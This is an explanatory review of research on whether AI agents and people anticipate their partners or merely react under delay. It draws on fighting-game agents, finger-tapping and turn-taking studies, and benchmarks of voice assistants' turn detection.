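Earlier simulations suggest a simpler explanation for the increase in contact under delay than the agents getting better at finding each other. In *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007) evolved agents to perform the human task. At first, the agents stopped at whatever they touched, whether partner, decoy or fixed object. This worked most of the time because the agents usually happened to meet each other first.

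When Di Paolo and colleagues added a short delay between a touch and the agent's sensation of it, the agents evolved to move back and forth across each other, much as some people do. The researchers suggest that people may also do this because they react late. If so, a longer delay should produce wider swings.

The same could happen in the simulation by Fernando and colleagues. An agent that runs into its partner while moving right learns of the touch one step later. By the time it can turn back, it has moved right twice more and is a tenth of the loop past the meeting point. When it turns back, it crosses its partner again and adds another contact. Agents without a delay also met and parted repeatedly, so the delay isn't the only cause of repeated contact. But overshooting could explain why delayed agents touched more often while earning less. Counting contacts can't distinguish overshooting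 from anticipation, just as counting clicks couldn't show whether people recognised their partners.

### Two agents that trained only with each other

Even if the agents did anticipate each other, their training makes it hard to tell what they had learned. Each agent met only one partner, and both earned reward for influencing and being influenced. An agent can increase this reward both by becoming easier to predict and by getting better at predicting. Since both networks have memory and every episode has the same length, a pair could also learn a routine timed partly from the start of the episode. Pairing an agent with a recording of its partner, or with an unfamiliar partner, would help distinguish these possibilities, but Fernando and colleagues report neither test.

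They also describe the mutual-information calculation as somewhat contrived. They chose by hand which events it counts. It misses any influence that takes longer than a few steps, although a person may be pleased by an imitation that comes much later. It assumes that agents can already tell which touches they caused.

No independent replication of the delay condition seems to have appeared. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero returned to the simulation later the same year in a theoretical paper, *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025). They repeat that agents rewarded for mutual influence prefer each other's company and can cooperate when only one has something to gain, but don't discuss the delay or report new experiments.

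The original paper proposes drawing two agents at random from a larger group for each episode, so that a policy would have to work with many partners. The researchers would then like to test these agents with people, provided the software can run without much lag of its own.

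## What happens to game-playing agents when their reactions are slowed?

The two agents on the circular track learned only from each other, and their reward depended on patterns of touch. Performance is easier to measure in competitive games, where an agent wins or loses. Fighting games suit the delay test particularly well because their attacks take a fraction of a second. With a delay about as long as a human reaction, an agent sees many of them too late to respond. Researchers have slowed agents in several of these games, and most did worse, though some still beat faster opponents. Neither result alone shows whether an agent had modelled its opponent.

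### Deciding while earlier actions are pending

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A delay breaks this assumption, because actions the agent has already chosen but that haven't yet taken effect also influence what happens next.

Lee and colleagues restore the Markov property by adding the queue of pending actions to the last observed state. The resulting delayed decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with |A|ᵈ times as many states, where |A| is the number of possible actions and d is the delay in time steps.

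Footsies, a minimal fighting game, has six actions, so a queue of three has 6³ = 216 possible contents. For Super Smash Bros. Melee, a Nintendo fighting game from 2001, *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified controller with 728 combinations of buttons, triggers and secondary stick, and 85 positions of the main stick. That makes 61,880 possible commands per frame, so a queue of 21 commands has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible contents.

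A neural network doesn't have to be trained on every queue of pending actions, since it can generalise from similar ones, but it must still learn what those actions will lead to. Alternatively, a separate model can predict the state in which the new action will take effect. The policy then acts on this prediction as though there were no delay.

### How much delay costs

Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, trained an agent without human-like reaction delay that could match and even surpass human professionals. According to Quartz's *a super smash bros playing ai has taught itself how to stomp*, the agent had practised against itself and so had adapted to an opponent that reacted faster than any human. It played slightly worse against characters it hadn't trained with, and one professional found a glitch in its play.

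A year later, Firoiu and colleagues removed the speed advantage by delaying the agents' actions. They gave each agent the full augmented state and first tested delays of up to five steps, or 333 ms, on six Atari games. Scores fell as the delay grew, although the results for Ms. Pacman were mixed. The agent usually plays alone against the machine in games like these, so a lower score may have nothing to do with a partner.

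In Melee, agents trained for one day against the game's built-in opponent at its hardest setting. Those with longer delays, up to 250 ms, learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. The built-in opponent is mostly deterministic, so an agent could in principle have predicted most of its moves at any of these delays, but the agents apparently had trouble learning to do so in a day.

Delay is difficult to handle partly because small differences in the game's state can change which action is best. Each Melee character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or being stunned, and an attack that would hit at one distance misses at a slightly greater one. A small error about the current state can therefore lead an agent to choose entirely the wrong action.

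### Predicting the present

The model that Firoiu and colleagues built to undo the delay takes a state and one action and estimates the next state. Call the model P and number the pending actions *q*₀, *q*₁ and so on, starting with the oldest. The prediction starts from the observed state *s* and applies the queue one action at a time:

ŝ₀ = *s*

ŝᵢ₊₁ = P(ŝᵢ, *q*ᵢ)

After *d* rounds, the model has estimated the state in which the new action will take effect. Training compares each estimate with the state that followed.

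Against the built-in opponent, agents with this model did slightly worse than agents without it. The model slows training, and the opponent was weak enough for the faster method to do better. But when agents with a 200 ms delay played each other, those that predicted all four steps of the delay did much better than those that predicted two or none.

Firoiu and colleagues then arranged games against "Professor Pro", the top Melee player in the UK, ranked 41st in the world. The first player to score four knockouts won each game.

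| Delay | Prediction | Training time | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 frames (200 ms) | None | 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 12 frames (200 ms) | Whole delay | 3 days | 3 | 5 |
| 14 frames (233 ms) | Whole delay | 10 days | 2 | 5 |

Winning five of 15 games at human reaction speed against such a player is impressive, but the comparison between the agents is weak evidence that prediction helped. If prediction made no difference and the three wins at 12 frames fell at random among the 14 games played at that delay, all three would land in the predictive agent's eight games about 15% of the time. The games between agents are better evidence.

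Prediction also takes time. At a delay of 18 frames, the program needed nine rounds of prediction for each action and couldn't keep up with a live game.

### The opponent as part of the environment

Firoiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the opponent, "effectively pretending that the opponent is a part of the environment". Its only inputs are the game state and the agent's own actions. Because the state includes the opponent's position, speed and animation, the model can still predict what the opponent will do, but only in the same way it predicts how a character will fall. It learns what usually follows from a given situation, averaged over the opponents in its training.

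Averaging makes predictions inaccurate when an opponent has real choices. Training penalises errors in position by their square, and the mean minimises expected squared error. If an opponent is equally likely to roll left or right, the model's best prediction puts it in the middle, where it won't be. The model also treats the parts of the state as independent, so it can't represent that the opponent will be either on the left and attacking or on the right and blocking.

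Much of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the opponent's choices. The agent's own pending actions largely determine what its character does over the next 200 ms, and a character stunned by a hit can't act for a while. An agent could therefore beat its rivals just by keeping better track of its own character. To find out whether the model had learned anything about opponents, one would have to measure its prediction errors when the opponent was free to act.

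The model has a recurrent memory, so it could in principle learn an opponent's habits during a match, but Firoiu and colleagues didn't test for this. They proposed a different model that takes both players' actions as inputs, so that an agent could predict the result of each move its opponent might make. That model would at least represent the opponent as having a choice of moves.

### Melee agents since 2018

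In his next Melee project, *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, Firoiu, writing as vladfi1, describes agents that first imitate recorded games between people and then improve by playing against themselves. People react slowly, so the moves in those recordings already allow for a delay. A delay may therefore hurt an agent that has learned from them less than one trained from scratch.

According to Janati and colleagues, the released Slippi-AI agents have delays of 18, 21 or 24 frames (300 to 400 ms), longer than the 250 ms reaction time that Firoiu and colleagues assumed for an average person. Janati and colleagues added no delay to their own agents, called Faynt, because they wanted the strongest possible player.

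Even so, slow agents won many of their games against agents that react almost at once. Partway through its training, the smaller Faynt agent, which reacts almost at once, lost all 34 of its games against Slippi-AI's Grandmaster release. It also lost 30 of 34 against a specialist in the character Fox that had a delay of 21 frames (350 ms). The larger Faynt agent won only 2 of 12 games against this specialist after it finished training, when both played Fox.

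More training reversed the smaller agent's results. It won 240 of 244 games against fourteen delayed releases, with both sides playing the same character. It also won all 68 games against a Slippi-AI agent with no delay, so the difference in reaction time can't fully explain its success. Janati and colleagues say they have not isolated the effect of delay.

Two of the Fox specialists come closer to a controlled comparison. Both play in the style of the same player, Cody, but one has a delay of 21 frames and the other 24. When the specialists played Fox, the larger Faynt agent beat the 21-frame specialist in 9 of 62 games and the 24-frame specialist in 20. The smaller Faynt agent beat them in 47 and 55 games, respectively. The three extra frames, or 50 ms, may have made the specialist noticeably weaker, unless the two differ in some other way.

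Neither project's account gives results against people, so we can't compare these agents directly with the one that took five games from Professor Pro.

An agent that wins with a delay of 350 ms can't be relying on quick reflexes, but it can cope with the delay without predicting its opponent's next move. The *project nabla writeup* (2022) describes how Melee players develop detailed "flowcharts", set strategies that cover several of the opponent's options. To choose a move that works against most replies, a player has to know what the game allows, but needs to know much less about the opponent.

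### Which attacks leave time to react?

In Melee it is hard to tell which decisions a given delay affects, but Footsies is simple enough that we can. Two characters move back and forth along a line, and a player loses the round when hit by a special attack. The game has no health bar or long combinations of attacks, so players spend most of it manoeuvring for an opening. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) turns Footsies into a training environment in which the experimenter can set the action delay.

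Every attack begins with a startup period, during which the opponent can see the attack but it can't yet hit. To block an attack on sight, an agent has to respond within that period. Its response comes after the action delay, plus up to four more frames because the agent chooses an action only every fourth frame. An agent can always block on sight if the startup is at least four frames longer than the delay, and never if the startup is shorter than the delay. In between, whether it can block depends on when the attack begins relative to the agent's next choice. The results below apply this rule to the game's own timings.

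| Attack | Startup | No delay | 4 frames (67 ms) | 8 frames (133 ms) | 12 frames (200 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral attack | 4 frames | Always | Sometimes | Never | Never |
| Directional attack | 3 frames | Sometimes | Never | Never | Never |
| Neutral special | 11 frames | Always | Always | Sometimes | Never |
| Directional special | 2 frames | Sometimes | Never | Never | Never |

At a delay of 12 frames, the shortest that Firoiu and colleagues thought plausible for a person, an agent cannot block any attack on sight. The neutral special is too fast by a single frame. A successful block at this delay must come from anticipation, even if only a lucky guess, or from a habit of blocking regardless of what the opponent is about to do. The game limits habitual blocking, because after three blocks the next attack breaks the player's guard.

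An agent with a 12-frame delay can still react to missed attacks, however. An attacker who misses needs time to recover, from 15 frames for the directional attack to 47 for the directional special. By the same rule, the delayed agent can always respond before the attacker recovers for three of the four attack types, and sometimes for the fourth. The real margins are somewhat tighter, because the counterattack also has a startup. In a single match, then, an agent may have to anticipate to block but can still react to punish a miss, so its win rate reflects both abilities.

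### Fast agents that only react

McDonald and colleagues trained agents by having them play against themselves with a delay of either 0 or 12 frames, and repeated the training five times at each delay. They tested the agents against two very simple opponents, one that pressed buttons at random and one that did nothing.

The agents with no delay won more often against the random opponent. They played badly against the opponent that did nothing, while agents with a 12-frame delay won nearly every game against it. McDonald and colleagues describe the undelayed agents as purely reactive and brittle. If an agent has learned to wait for its opponent's mistakes, an opponent that never moves gives it nothing to react to.

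The experiment shows that delay changed the style of play by making waiting less effective, but with these opponents it can't show that delay forced the slower agents to anticipate. Nobody can anticipate the next button press of an opponent that chooses at random, so quick reactions are a natural advantage against it. The motionless opponent is perfectly predictable, but an agent can beat it just by walking up and attacking. McDonald and colleagues also found that play became nearly random at high delays.

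The agents' networks are feedforward and have no memory, so an agent's choice depends only on what it observes at that moment. The agent therefore cannot learn about a particular opponent during a game. It responds the same way to two opponents who are in the same position and doing the same thing, even if one has attacked from that position ten times in a row and the other never has. At most, the networks can encode how a typical opponent behaves, which here means an opponent like the agents themselves.

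An agent can still anticipate some moves from general knowledge of the game. In Footsies, a player can turn an ordinary attack into a neutral special by pressing attack again, so an agent that sees an ordinary attack begin has some warning that a special may follow, whoever the opponent is.

The agents also have incomplete information about themselves. At a delay of 12 frames, an agent has three actions pending, but its observation includes only one previous action. The other two could be any of 36 combinations. If an agent performs worse under delay, part of the reason could therefore be that it doesn't know what its own character is about to do.

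An agent without memory can still learn about one particular opponent during training. McDonald and colleagues took each finished agent from their main experiments, which used a delay of 8 frames, and trained new agents solely to beat it. The original agents won few of these games. Agents trained with one method, EMAgnet, did well against agents from two of the other methods but lost most consistently to adversaries trained to beat them. An agent can therefore play well against opponents in general and still have habits that an adversary trained against it learns to exploit.

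### Winning by repeating one move

An agent specialised for one opponent may not be predicting anything. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents to play Street Fighter II against Ryu, one of the game's scripted characters. They varied how often an agent could choose a new action, and between choices the agent continued its last one.

Making an agent choose actions less often is a different handicap from a constant action delay, because the agent can still respond at once to anything that happens just before it chooses. But if it chooses only once a second, it responds to an event at a random moment half a second late on average. Such an agent would probably do badly in a fast fighting game.

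The agent that chose moves less often won all 100 of its test games against Ryu, while an agent that chose 15 times a second won only 74%. Nguyen and colleagues found that their agents tended to repeat the same few moves, which the scripted opponent couldn't handle. Choosing less often made this strategy easier to learn, but a policy that always repeats the same move needs no model of its partner.

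The agent that chose once a second won an average of 10% of its games against the game's other eleven characters, and the agent that chose 15 times a second won only slightly more, 14%. When Nguyen and colleagues trained one type of agent from scratch against each character separately, it could win every game against that character. They suspect that each scripted opponent has its own weakness. An agent may therefore have learned only which move to repeat against its opponent.

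### Different delays for different partners

An agent with several partners may have older information about some of them than about others. *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that, at step 3, still sees one teammate as it was at step 0, while the rest of its information is more recent. The agent's observation then mixes several moments and doesn't match the true state of the game at any of them.

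For a single agent, delaying observations and delaying actions create equivalent decision problems. Fu and colleagues argue that this equivalence does not hold in a team, because each agent's actions arrive with their own delay and change the state that the others are responding to. The reaction limit still exists, but the experimenter has to calculate it separately for each partner and, if the delays vary, for each moment.

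Fu and colleagues tested standard learning methods on three simple movement tasks and three small StarCraft battles. When observations arrived late, performance fell severely on all six, and the win rate in two of the battles approached zero. To correct for the delay, they trained a "compensator" that reconstructs what each agent would be seeing without it. The compensator uses the agent's recent observations and actions, along with the age of each part of the observation. One version predicts one step at a time until every part is up to date, while a faster version makes the whole prediction at once.

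The full system also starts training with undelayed observations and gradually replaces them with reconstructed ones, guided by a teacher trained under short delays. On some tasks, the resulting agents performed as well as agents trained and tested with no delay, but they adapted less well to new delays in the StarCraft battles than in the simpler tasks.

The compensator comes closer to a partner model than the Melee predictor does, because it updates its information about each of the other agents separately. Fu and colleagues train it alongside the policies because they expect that its predictions could become unreliable once the agents change their behaviour. A predictor that depends so much on its partners' current behaviour has presumably learned something about their policies, though inspecting the network would be a more direct way to find out what.

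In one of the movement tasks, three pursuers chase a prey whose policy Fu and colleagues trained beforehand and then fixed, so learning this prey's habits would be enough to catch it. They test their agents with delays that weren't used in training, but report no comparable test with an unfamiliar prey. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the compensator has learned how prey generally flee or only how this one does.

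In the tests with fixed delays, agents that had trained with delay but without the compensator did worse when the delay shrank to between 0 and 2 steps, even though they had more recent information than in training. So if an experimenter changes the delay after training and the score falls, the agent may simply be unused to the new timing.

Janati and colleagues suggest training a single Melee policy whose delay the experimenter can set. This would avoid this problem because the agent would have practised at every delay, and it would remove the training differences that complicate comparisons between separate agents. Testing the policy against familiar and unfamiliar opponents at each delay would show whether knowing the opponent helps more as reactions get slower.

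## What do timing studies of people tapping and talking together show?

Researchers can't set a person's delay as exactly as McDonald and colleagues set that of their Footsies agents, so they have to estimate it. A rough estimate is enough when people act much sooner than the delay would allow if they were only reacting. Ensemble musicians typically play supposedly simultaneous notes within 30 to 50 ms of each other, as van der Steen and Keller (2013) report in *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization*. The fastest reactions to a sound take about 100 ms, so the musicians can't be waiting to hear each other's notes before they play. It is harder to establish exactly what they anticipate, and researchers often study this with a simpler task, finger tapping.

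### Tapping to a changing tempo

In the basic experiment, a person taps a finger in time with a series of tones. Most people tap slightly before each tone. Some researchers take this lead as a sign of prediction, but van der Steen and Keller point out that it could also come from underestimating the time between tones. Coupled oscillators can also produce a lead without any prediction. If the tones are regular, someone who has picked up the beat could keep tapping in time for a while after the sound stops.

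A changing tempo is a better test. Researchers correlate the intervals between a person's taps with the current intervals between tones (the lag-0 correlation) and with the previous ones (the lag-1 correlation). Dividing the first by the second gives the prediction–tracking ratio. Researchers take a ratio above 1 to mean that the person is mainly predicting the tempo, and a ratio below 1 to mean that the person is mainly tracking it, following each change after it has happened.

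Suppose the tone intervals are 600, 550, 500, 450, 500 and 550 ms, repeated over and over. Four people who tap according to different rules would get these results:

| Rule for each tap interval | Tap intervals (ms) | Lag-0 correlation | Lag-1 correlation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the current tone interval perfectly | 600, 550, 500, 450, 500, 550 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 2.20 |
| Repeat the previous tone interval | 550, 600, 550, 500, 450, 500 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
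| Take the average of the two | 575, 575, 525, 475, 475, 525 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Assume the last change will continue | 600, 650, 500, 450, 400, 550 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Even a tapper who predicted every interval perfectly would show a lag-1 correlation of 0.45, because neighbouring tone intervals resemble each other. A tapper who repeats the previous interval is like an agent that copies its partner's last move. These taps can still land closer to the tone than any reaction to it could, so the tapper may be anticipating the tones while only reacting to changes in tempo.

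The last rule in the table is a form of prediction, and it gets four of the six intervals exactly right. But it misses by 100 ms each time the tempo switches between speeding up and slowing down, and these errors bring the ratio below 1. So someone can have a ratio below 1 and still be predicting. People also overshoot and undershoot when the tempo alternates in this way, which van der Steen and Keller take as evidence that tappers predict from one interval to the next.

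A high ratio can also mislead. Someone who tapped exactly 150 ms after every tone would be reacting, but each tap interval would equal the current tone interval because the same lag applies at both ends, so they would get the same ratio as a perfect predictor. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the time between each tone and its tap with the estimated shortest time in which a person could react.

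Pecenka, Engel and Keller (2013) report both measures in *Neural correlates of auditory temporal predictions during sensorimotor synchronization*. They asked 18 musicians to tap to tones whose spacing changed gradually between 600 and 387 ms, while unfamiliar objects appeared one after another on a screen. In the easiest condition, the musicians only watched the objects. In the harder ones, they also counted how often an object matched the previous one, or the one before that.

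The average ratio fell from 1.01 to 0.99 and then 0.98 as the memory task got harder, and the number of musicians with a ratio above 1 fell from 13 to 9 and then 6. Gradual changes in tempo leave little room for larger differences. If neighbouring tone intervals had a correlation of 0.95, a perfect predictor's uncorrected ratio would be only 1.05. Pecenka and colleagues corrected for the similarity between neighbouring intervals and still got ratios close to 1. Musicians with slightly higher ratios nevertheless tapped much more steadily.

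The musicians' taps missed the tones by an average of 52 ms in the easiest condition and 59 ms in the hardest, so most taps were too close to the tones to have been reactions to them. The memory task made the timing of the taps match the current interval between tones less well, but did not change how well it matched the previous interval. Predicting a tempo therefore seems to use working memory in a way that tracking it does not. But a computer played the tones and their tempo followed smooth curves, so the musicians only needed to know how tempos tend to change, not anything about a partner.

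### Two people tapping together

Van der Steen and Keller describe an experiment in which Konvalinka and colleagues (2010) had pairs of people tap together. Both members of a pair tried to keep to a given beat while synchronising with what they heard. Depending on the condition, they heard a metronome, their own taps, the taps of one member of the pair, or each other's taps.

People synchronised with each other as well as they did with a metronome, even though a person's timing is much less regular. When each could hear the other, their tap intervals were negatively correlated at lag 0 and positively correlated at lag 1. If one person left an unusually long interval, the other tended to leave a short one at the same time and a long one next.

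Two people who only corrected their errors would produce the same pattern. Suppose Ann and Ben keep the same steady beat, apart from small random errors, and each tries to remove half of the last gap between their taps. If Ann taps 20 ms after Ben, she shortens her next interval by 10 ms and he lengthens his by 10 ms, so their intervals change in opposite directions at the same step. If Ann leaves a long interval, she taps late and Ben waits longer next time, so his next interval is also long. If their random errors are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between their intervals is exactly −1/3 at lag 0 and +1/3 at lag 1, although neither person predicts the other's errors.

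Konvalinka and colleagues concluded that both people were continually adapting to each other. As with the pairs in perceptual crossing, the two can do well together without either being good at predicting the other. To tap together at all, each still has to expect the other's next tap at roughly the usual interval, and they react to departures from that interval.

Better prediction seems to help pairs coordinate. Pecenka and colleagues report an earlier study in which people's prediction–tracking ratios affected how well they coordinated with a partner. People with higher ratios also tended to have more musical experience and to say they took other players' perspectives when making music.

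Researchers can separate the two people's contributions by replacing one of them with a program that corrects a known fraction of each timing error. Van der Steen and Keller's program, ADAM, can also anticipate the person's next tap. It fits a curve to their last few tap intervals, extrapolates to the next one, and aims its tone at the predicted moment.

### Why people must plan before it is their turn

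Torreira and colleagues pointed out that the gaps between speakers in conversation are so short that people must start planning a reply before the other person has finished. In *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, Levinson and Torreira (2015) estimate how much earlier they must start. The gap is typically about 200 ms, but naming a picture with a single word takes about 600 ms. This includes 175 ms to settle on the concept, 75 ms to find the word, 205 ms to work out its sounds and syllables, and 145 ms to prepare to articulate it. Naming two objects takes 740 to 800 ms. Someone who replies after 200 ms with a word that takes 600 ms to prepare must have started preparing it at least 400 ms before the previous speaker stopped.

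Heldner and Edlund found in 2010 that 41 to 45% of speaker changes in their recordings came more than 200 ms after the previous speaker stopped, and suggested that these could be reactions to silence. Levinson and Torreira reply that a listener needs about 200 ms to recognise a silence, because consonants such as *p* and *t* can last up to 180 ms. Producing a single vowel that the listener has already prepared takes another 200 ms, and choosing between two prepared responses takes 350 ms. A listener reacting to silence could therefore start speaking no sooner than about 400 ms after the speech stops, or 550 ms when choosing between two responses. Since 70 to 82% of the speaker changes came within 500 ms, reactions to silence can account for only a minority of them.

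This argument is a delay test that uses an estimated reaction limit, and it applies only to reactions to silence. Levinson and Torreira accept that people may also react to the melody or lengthening of the last syllables, which they hear before the silence begins. The breathing study by Torreira and colleagues pointed to this kind of trigger.

A quiz experiment by Bögels and colleagues, which Levinson and Torreira describe, gives more direct evidence of early planning. Some questions had the crucial clue early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and others had it at the end ("Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?"). Brain activity associated with producing speech appeared within 500 ms of the clue, even when more of the question was still to come. The researchers compared this activity with that of participants who only had to remember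 the questions, so it wasn't just a sign of understanding them.

### How fast are real replies?

Meyer (2023), in *Timing in Conversation*, agrees with most of this account, but argues that laboratory delays can't simply be carried over to conversation. People in the quiz experiment answered about 300 ms sooner when the clue came early, but still took 650 ms on average. In two similar experiments, the fastest conditions averaged 498 and 749 ms. All three averages are well above the usual gap in conversation, even though participants could plan ahead.

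Meyer argues that the people answering hadn't finished planning when the question ended, partly because listening interferes with choosing words. When a question was predictable enough, as in "Are dogs your favourite animal?", people answered in just over 200 ms, which is about how long it takes to start saying a reply that is already fully planned.

People can also make planning easier in conversation. Laboratory tasks often require a particular kind of sentence, spoken without hesitation, but someone chatting to a friend can say "Well…" and work out the rest while talking, often disfluently. So we can't infer from laboratory planning times how much of a reply someone needs to have ready before starting to speak.

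Many apparent replies aren't replies. Meyer describes an analysis of German conversations in which software had divided the speech into turns. Half of these turns lasted no more than a second, and the most common length was one word. Turns this short don't give the other person time to plan a response, yet the gaps between them were close to zero.

Of the segments, 23% were backchannels, such as "uhu" or "yeah", which encourage the other person to go on. Another 24% were continuations of something the same speaker had begun. Most of these arose when both people talked at once and the software split their speech into alternating fragments. Once the researchers had joined the continuations to what came before, the median turn lasted 3.4 seconds, which is usually long enough to plan a reply, and the gaps between turns were still close to zero.

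If a storyteller carries on after a listener's "yeah", the software records a rapid change of speaker, but the storyteller hasn't had to understand or answer anything. The "yeah" needs little preparation either, since it would fit almost anywhere in the story. In American telephone calls, Levinson and Torreira found a backchannel or brief agreement in 73% of the 200 overlaps they examined. Including such cases would exaggerate how often people anticipate what their partner will say.

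People don't always plan as early as they can. Sjerps and Meyer had participants listen to a description of four objects and then describe four others, which they could see from the start. Participants usually looked at their own objects only when the speaker was about to name the last object in the first set. Meyer suggests that waiting saves people from holding a finished sentence in memory while they listen.

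### Planning early and starting on cue

If people plan a reply early but wait for a sign that the turn is over before speaking, an experiment should be able to affect planning and starting separately. Barthel, Meyer and Levinson (2017) tried this in *Next Speakers Plan Their Turn Early and Speak after Turn-Final "Go-Signals"*. German-speaking participants heard a woman in another room list the objects on her screen, then had to name any further objects on their own screens. The woman was working with the researchers and played recordings of herself at the key moments. An eye tracker showed when participants looked away from the objects she listed and towards the ones they would have to name.

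Some lists had "and" before the last object, a sign that only one more was coming. When participants heard it, they looked at their own objects earlier and replied about 90 ms sooner. The researchers also altered some recordings to remove the fall in pitch that marks the end of a list in German. Participants replied about 60 ms sooner when the fall was present, with no detectable difference in when they looked at their own objects. Barthel and colleagues conclude that "and" allowed people to start planning earlier, and that they used the falling pitch to judge when to start speaking.

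The average reply took about a second, so this experiment doesn't show how people manage a gap of 200 ms. With replies this slow, comparing reply times with an estimated reaction limit couldn't have revealed any anticipation. The evidence comes from comparing the same task with and without each cue. Like the breathing study, this experiment suggests that a single reply can combine anticipation of what the partner is saying with a reaction to how the partner finishes.

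### Do voice assistants predict the end of a turn?

According to *Everything Counts* (2025), voice assistants usually use a detector to separate speech from silence, and reply once a silence has lasted long enough. OpenAI hadn't disclosed how ChatGPT's advanced voice mode took turns, but its developer documentation suggested that the mode used this method. Commercial systems may add a small language model that judges whether the speaker's sentence sounds complete, but according to *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), they run it when they detect silence.

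Full-duplex systems can listen and speak at once, so in principle they could start speaking before the other person stops, and some do. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) lists Moshi, an openly available speech model, among those that can reply with almost no gap. Others still wait, such as the system in *TASTE2* (2026), which begins its ordinary replies after detecting that speech has ended.

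*TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 systems using 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors. Excluding interruptions, the actors began speaking a median of 151 ms before their partner finished, whereas speakers usually begin 200 ms after. The actors probably started earlier because their conversations included lively arguments and joint problem-solving, with a lot of overlap. Results for six of the systems, tested on a subset of the conversations, show how much a system's timing depends on its tolerance for false alarms.

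| System | Turn ends detected | Pauses mistaken for turn ends | Median timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple volume detector | 71.8% | 63.2% | 117 ms before the end |
| OpenAI Realtime, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms after |
| Voice activity projection (VAP) | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms after |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 ms after |
| OpenAI Realtime, silence and meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms after |
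| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms after |

The volume detector is the simplest of the six and the only one whose typical response comes before the end of the turn. It responds to nearly every drop in volume, and some of those drops come just before the speaker finishes. It is therefore sometimes early and right by chance, but it would interrupt people constantly.

VAP, by contrast, forecasts whether each person will be talking in the near future. It still signals the end of a turn 368 ms late, because Jiang and colleagues set its threshold to keep false alarms low. A lower threshold would make it faster but cause more false alarms. None of the systems that kept false alarms within the researchers' limit came close to the timing of the human speakers.

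These figures measure more than prediction. The figures for Gemini and Moshi include the time needed to produce a reply, and Gemini's also includes network delay, while VAP only has to signal that the turn is over. The scoring also limits how much anticipation a system can show, because a signal more than 250 ms before the end of a turn doesn't count as a detection, even if the prediction is correct.

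A system may also contain information about the end of a turn without acting on it. In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) connected two copies of Moshi and had them talk about booking a medical appointment. They trained a small network to predict from one copy's internal activity when the other would reach a pause. The network did better than chance even when the activity was nearly two seconds old. Riera and colleagues consider this result optimistic because the conversations were all short and began the same way, so the network may have just learned their usual rhythm.

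*Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue*, by Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), describes a model trained specifically to predict from a person's speech whether they will finish within a set time, up to 2.56 seconds ahead. In one test with a 640 ms window, the model typically gave its first valid warning 640 ms before the speaker finished, compared with 160 ms for a version of VAP that the researchers had adapted for the task.

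A model that gave warnings all the time would also score 640 ms, so it matters how often the warnings were wrong. The new model gave at least one warning too early to count in 66% of turns, compared with 68% for VAP, and the two wasted about the same amount of computation on false starts. The new model's longer lead therefore didn't come from giving more warnings. It did better on task-oriented conversations, such as making a booking, than on casual telephone calls, which are harder to predict.

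False starts are tolerable because the user never hears them. When the model predicts that a turn is about to end, the system begins preparing a reply and stores the audio. It plays the reply only after a separate detector confirms that the person has finished. In a test of the whole system, this cut the average delay from 1,195 to 690 ms. Levinson and Torreira propose that people do much the same, planning a reply early and waiting for a later cue to start speaking.

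When a listener should respond depends on the situation. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) compared 11 systems with people in situations that called for different timing. When a speaker invited a brief response such as "mm-hm", people who gave one started before the speaker had finished in 63% of cases. A system called PersonaPlex did so in 14% of cases and the others in less than 6%. After a rhetorical question, only 7% of people spoke within a second, whereas Moshi, another of the systems, nearly always did. The annotators who classified these situations could see how the human listener had responded, which may have made the human timing look more appropriate than it was.

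Shamsaie and Modarressi also tested whether the systems adjusted to a particular speaker. They gave each system a profile of the person it was listening to, including how long that person usually paused, and then swapped it for the profile of someone with opposite habits. The swap hardly affected the timing of the systems' responses, which differed by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), compared with 0.23 for people. But most of the systems received the profile as a written summary, so the test doesn't show whether they could learn a partner's habits by listening.

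## Can a system run ahead of its partner without predicting it?

Roman, Washburn and colleagues (2019) found in *Delayed feedback embedded in perception-action coordination cycles results in anticipation behavior* that a single simulated oscillator can reproduce people's habit of tapping slightly ahead of a metronome. The oscillator received its own activity 222 ms late and had no separate mechanism for predicting the next beat. It ran ahead because of the delay. Physicists call this effect anticipatory synchronization and have also produced it in lasers and electronic circuits. An agent might therefore be able to act before its reaction limit without having a model of its partner.

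### How a delay can produce a lead

Suppose someone is steering a toy car, trying to keep it level with another car, and can see both cars only on a screen. The screen shows the other car live and their own car half a second late. To make the cars look level, they have to drive half a second ahead of the other car. They can do this without working out where the other car is going, just by speeding up when their own car appears to be behind and slowing down when it appears to be in front.

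Voss described the effect mathematically in 2000. The version that Calvo, Chialvo and colleagues, in *Anticipated synchronization*, consider most useful has a driver, whose state at time *t* is *x*(*t*), and a follower, whose state is *y*(*t*):

*x*′(*t*) = *f*(*x*(*t*))

*y*′(*t*) = *f*(*y*(*t*)) + *k*[*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − τ)]

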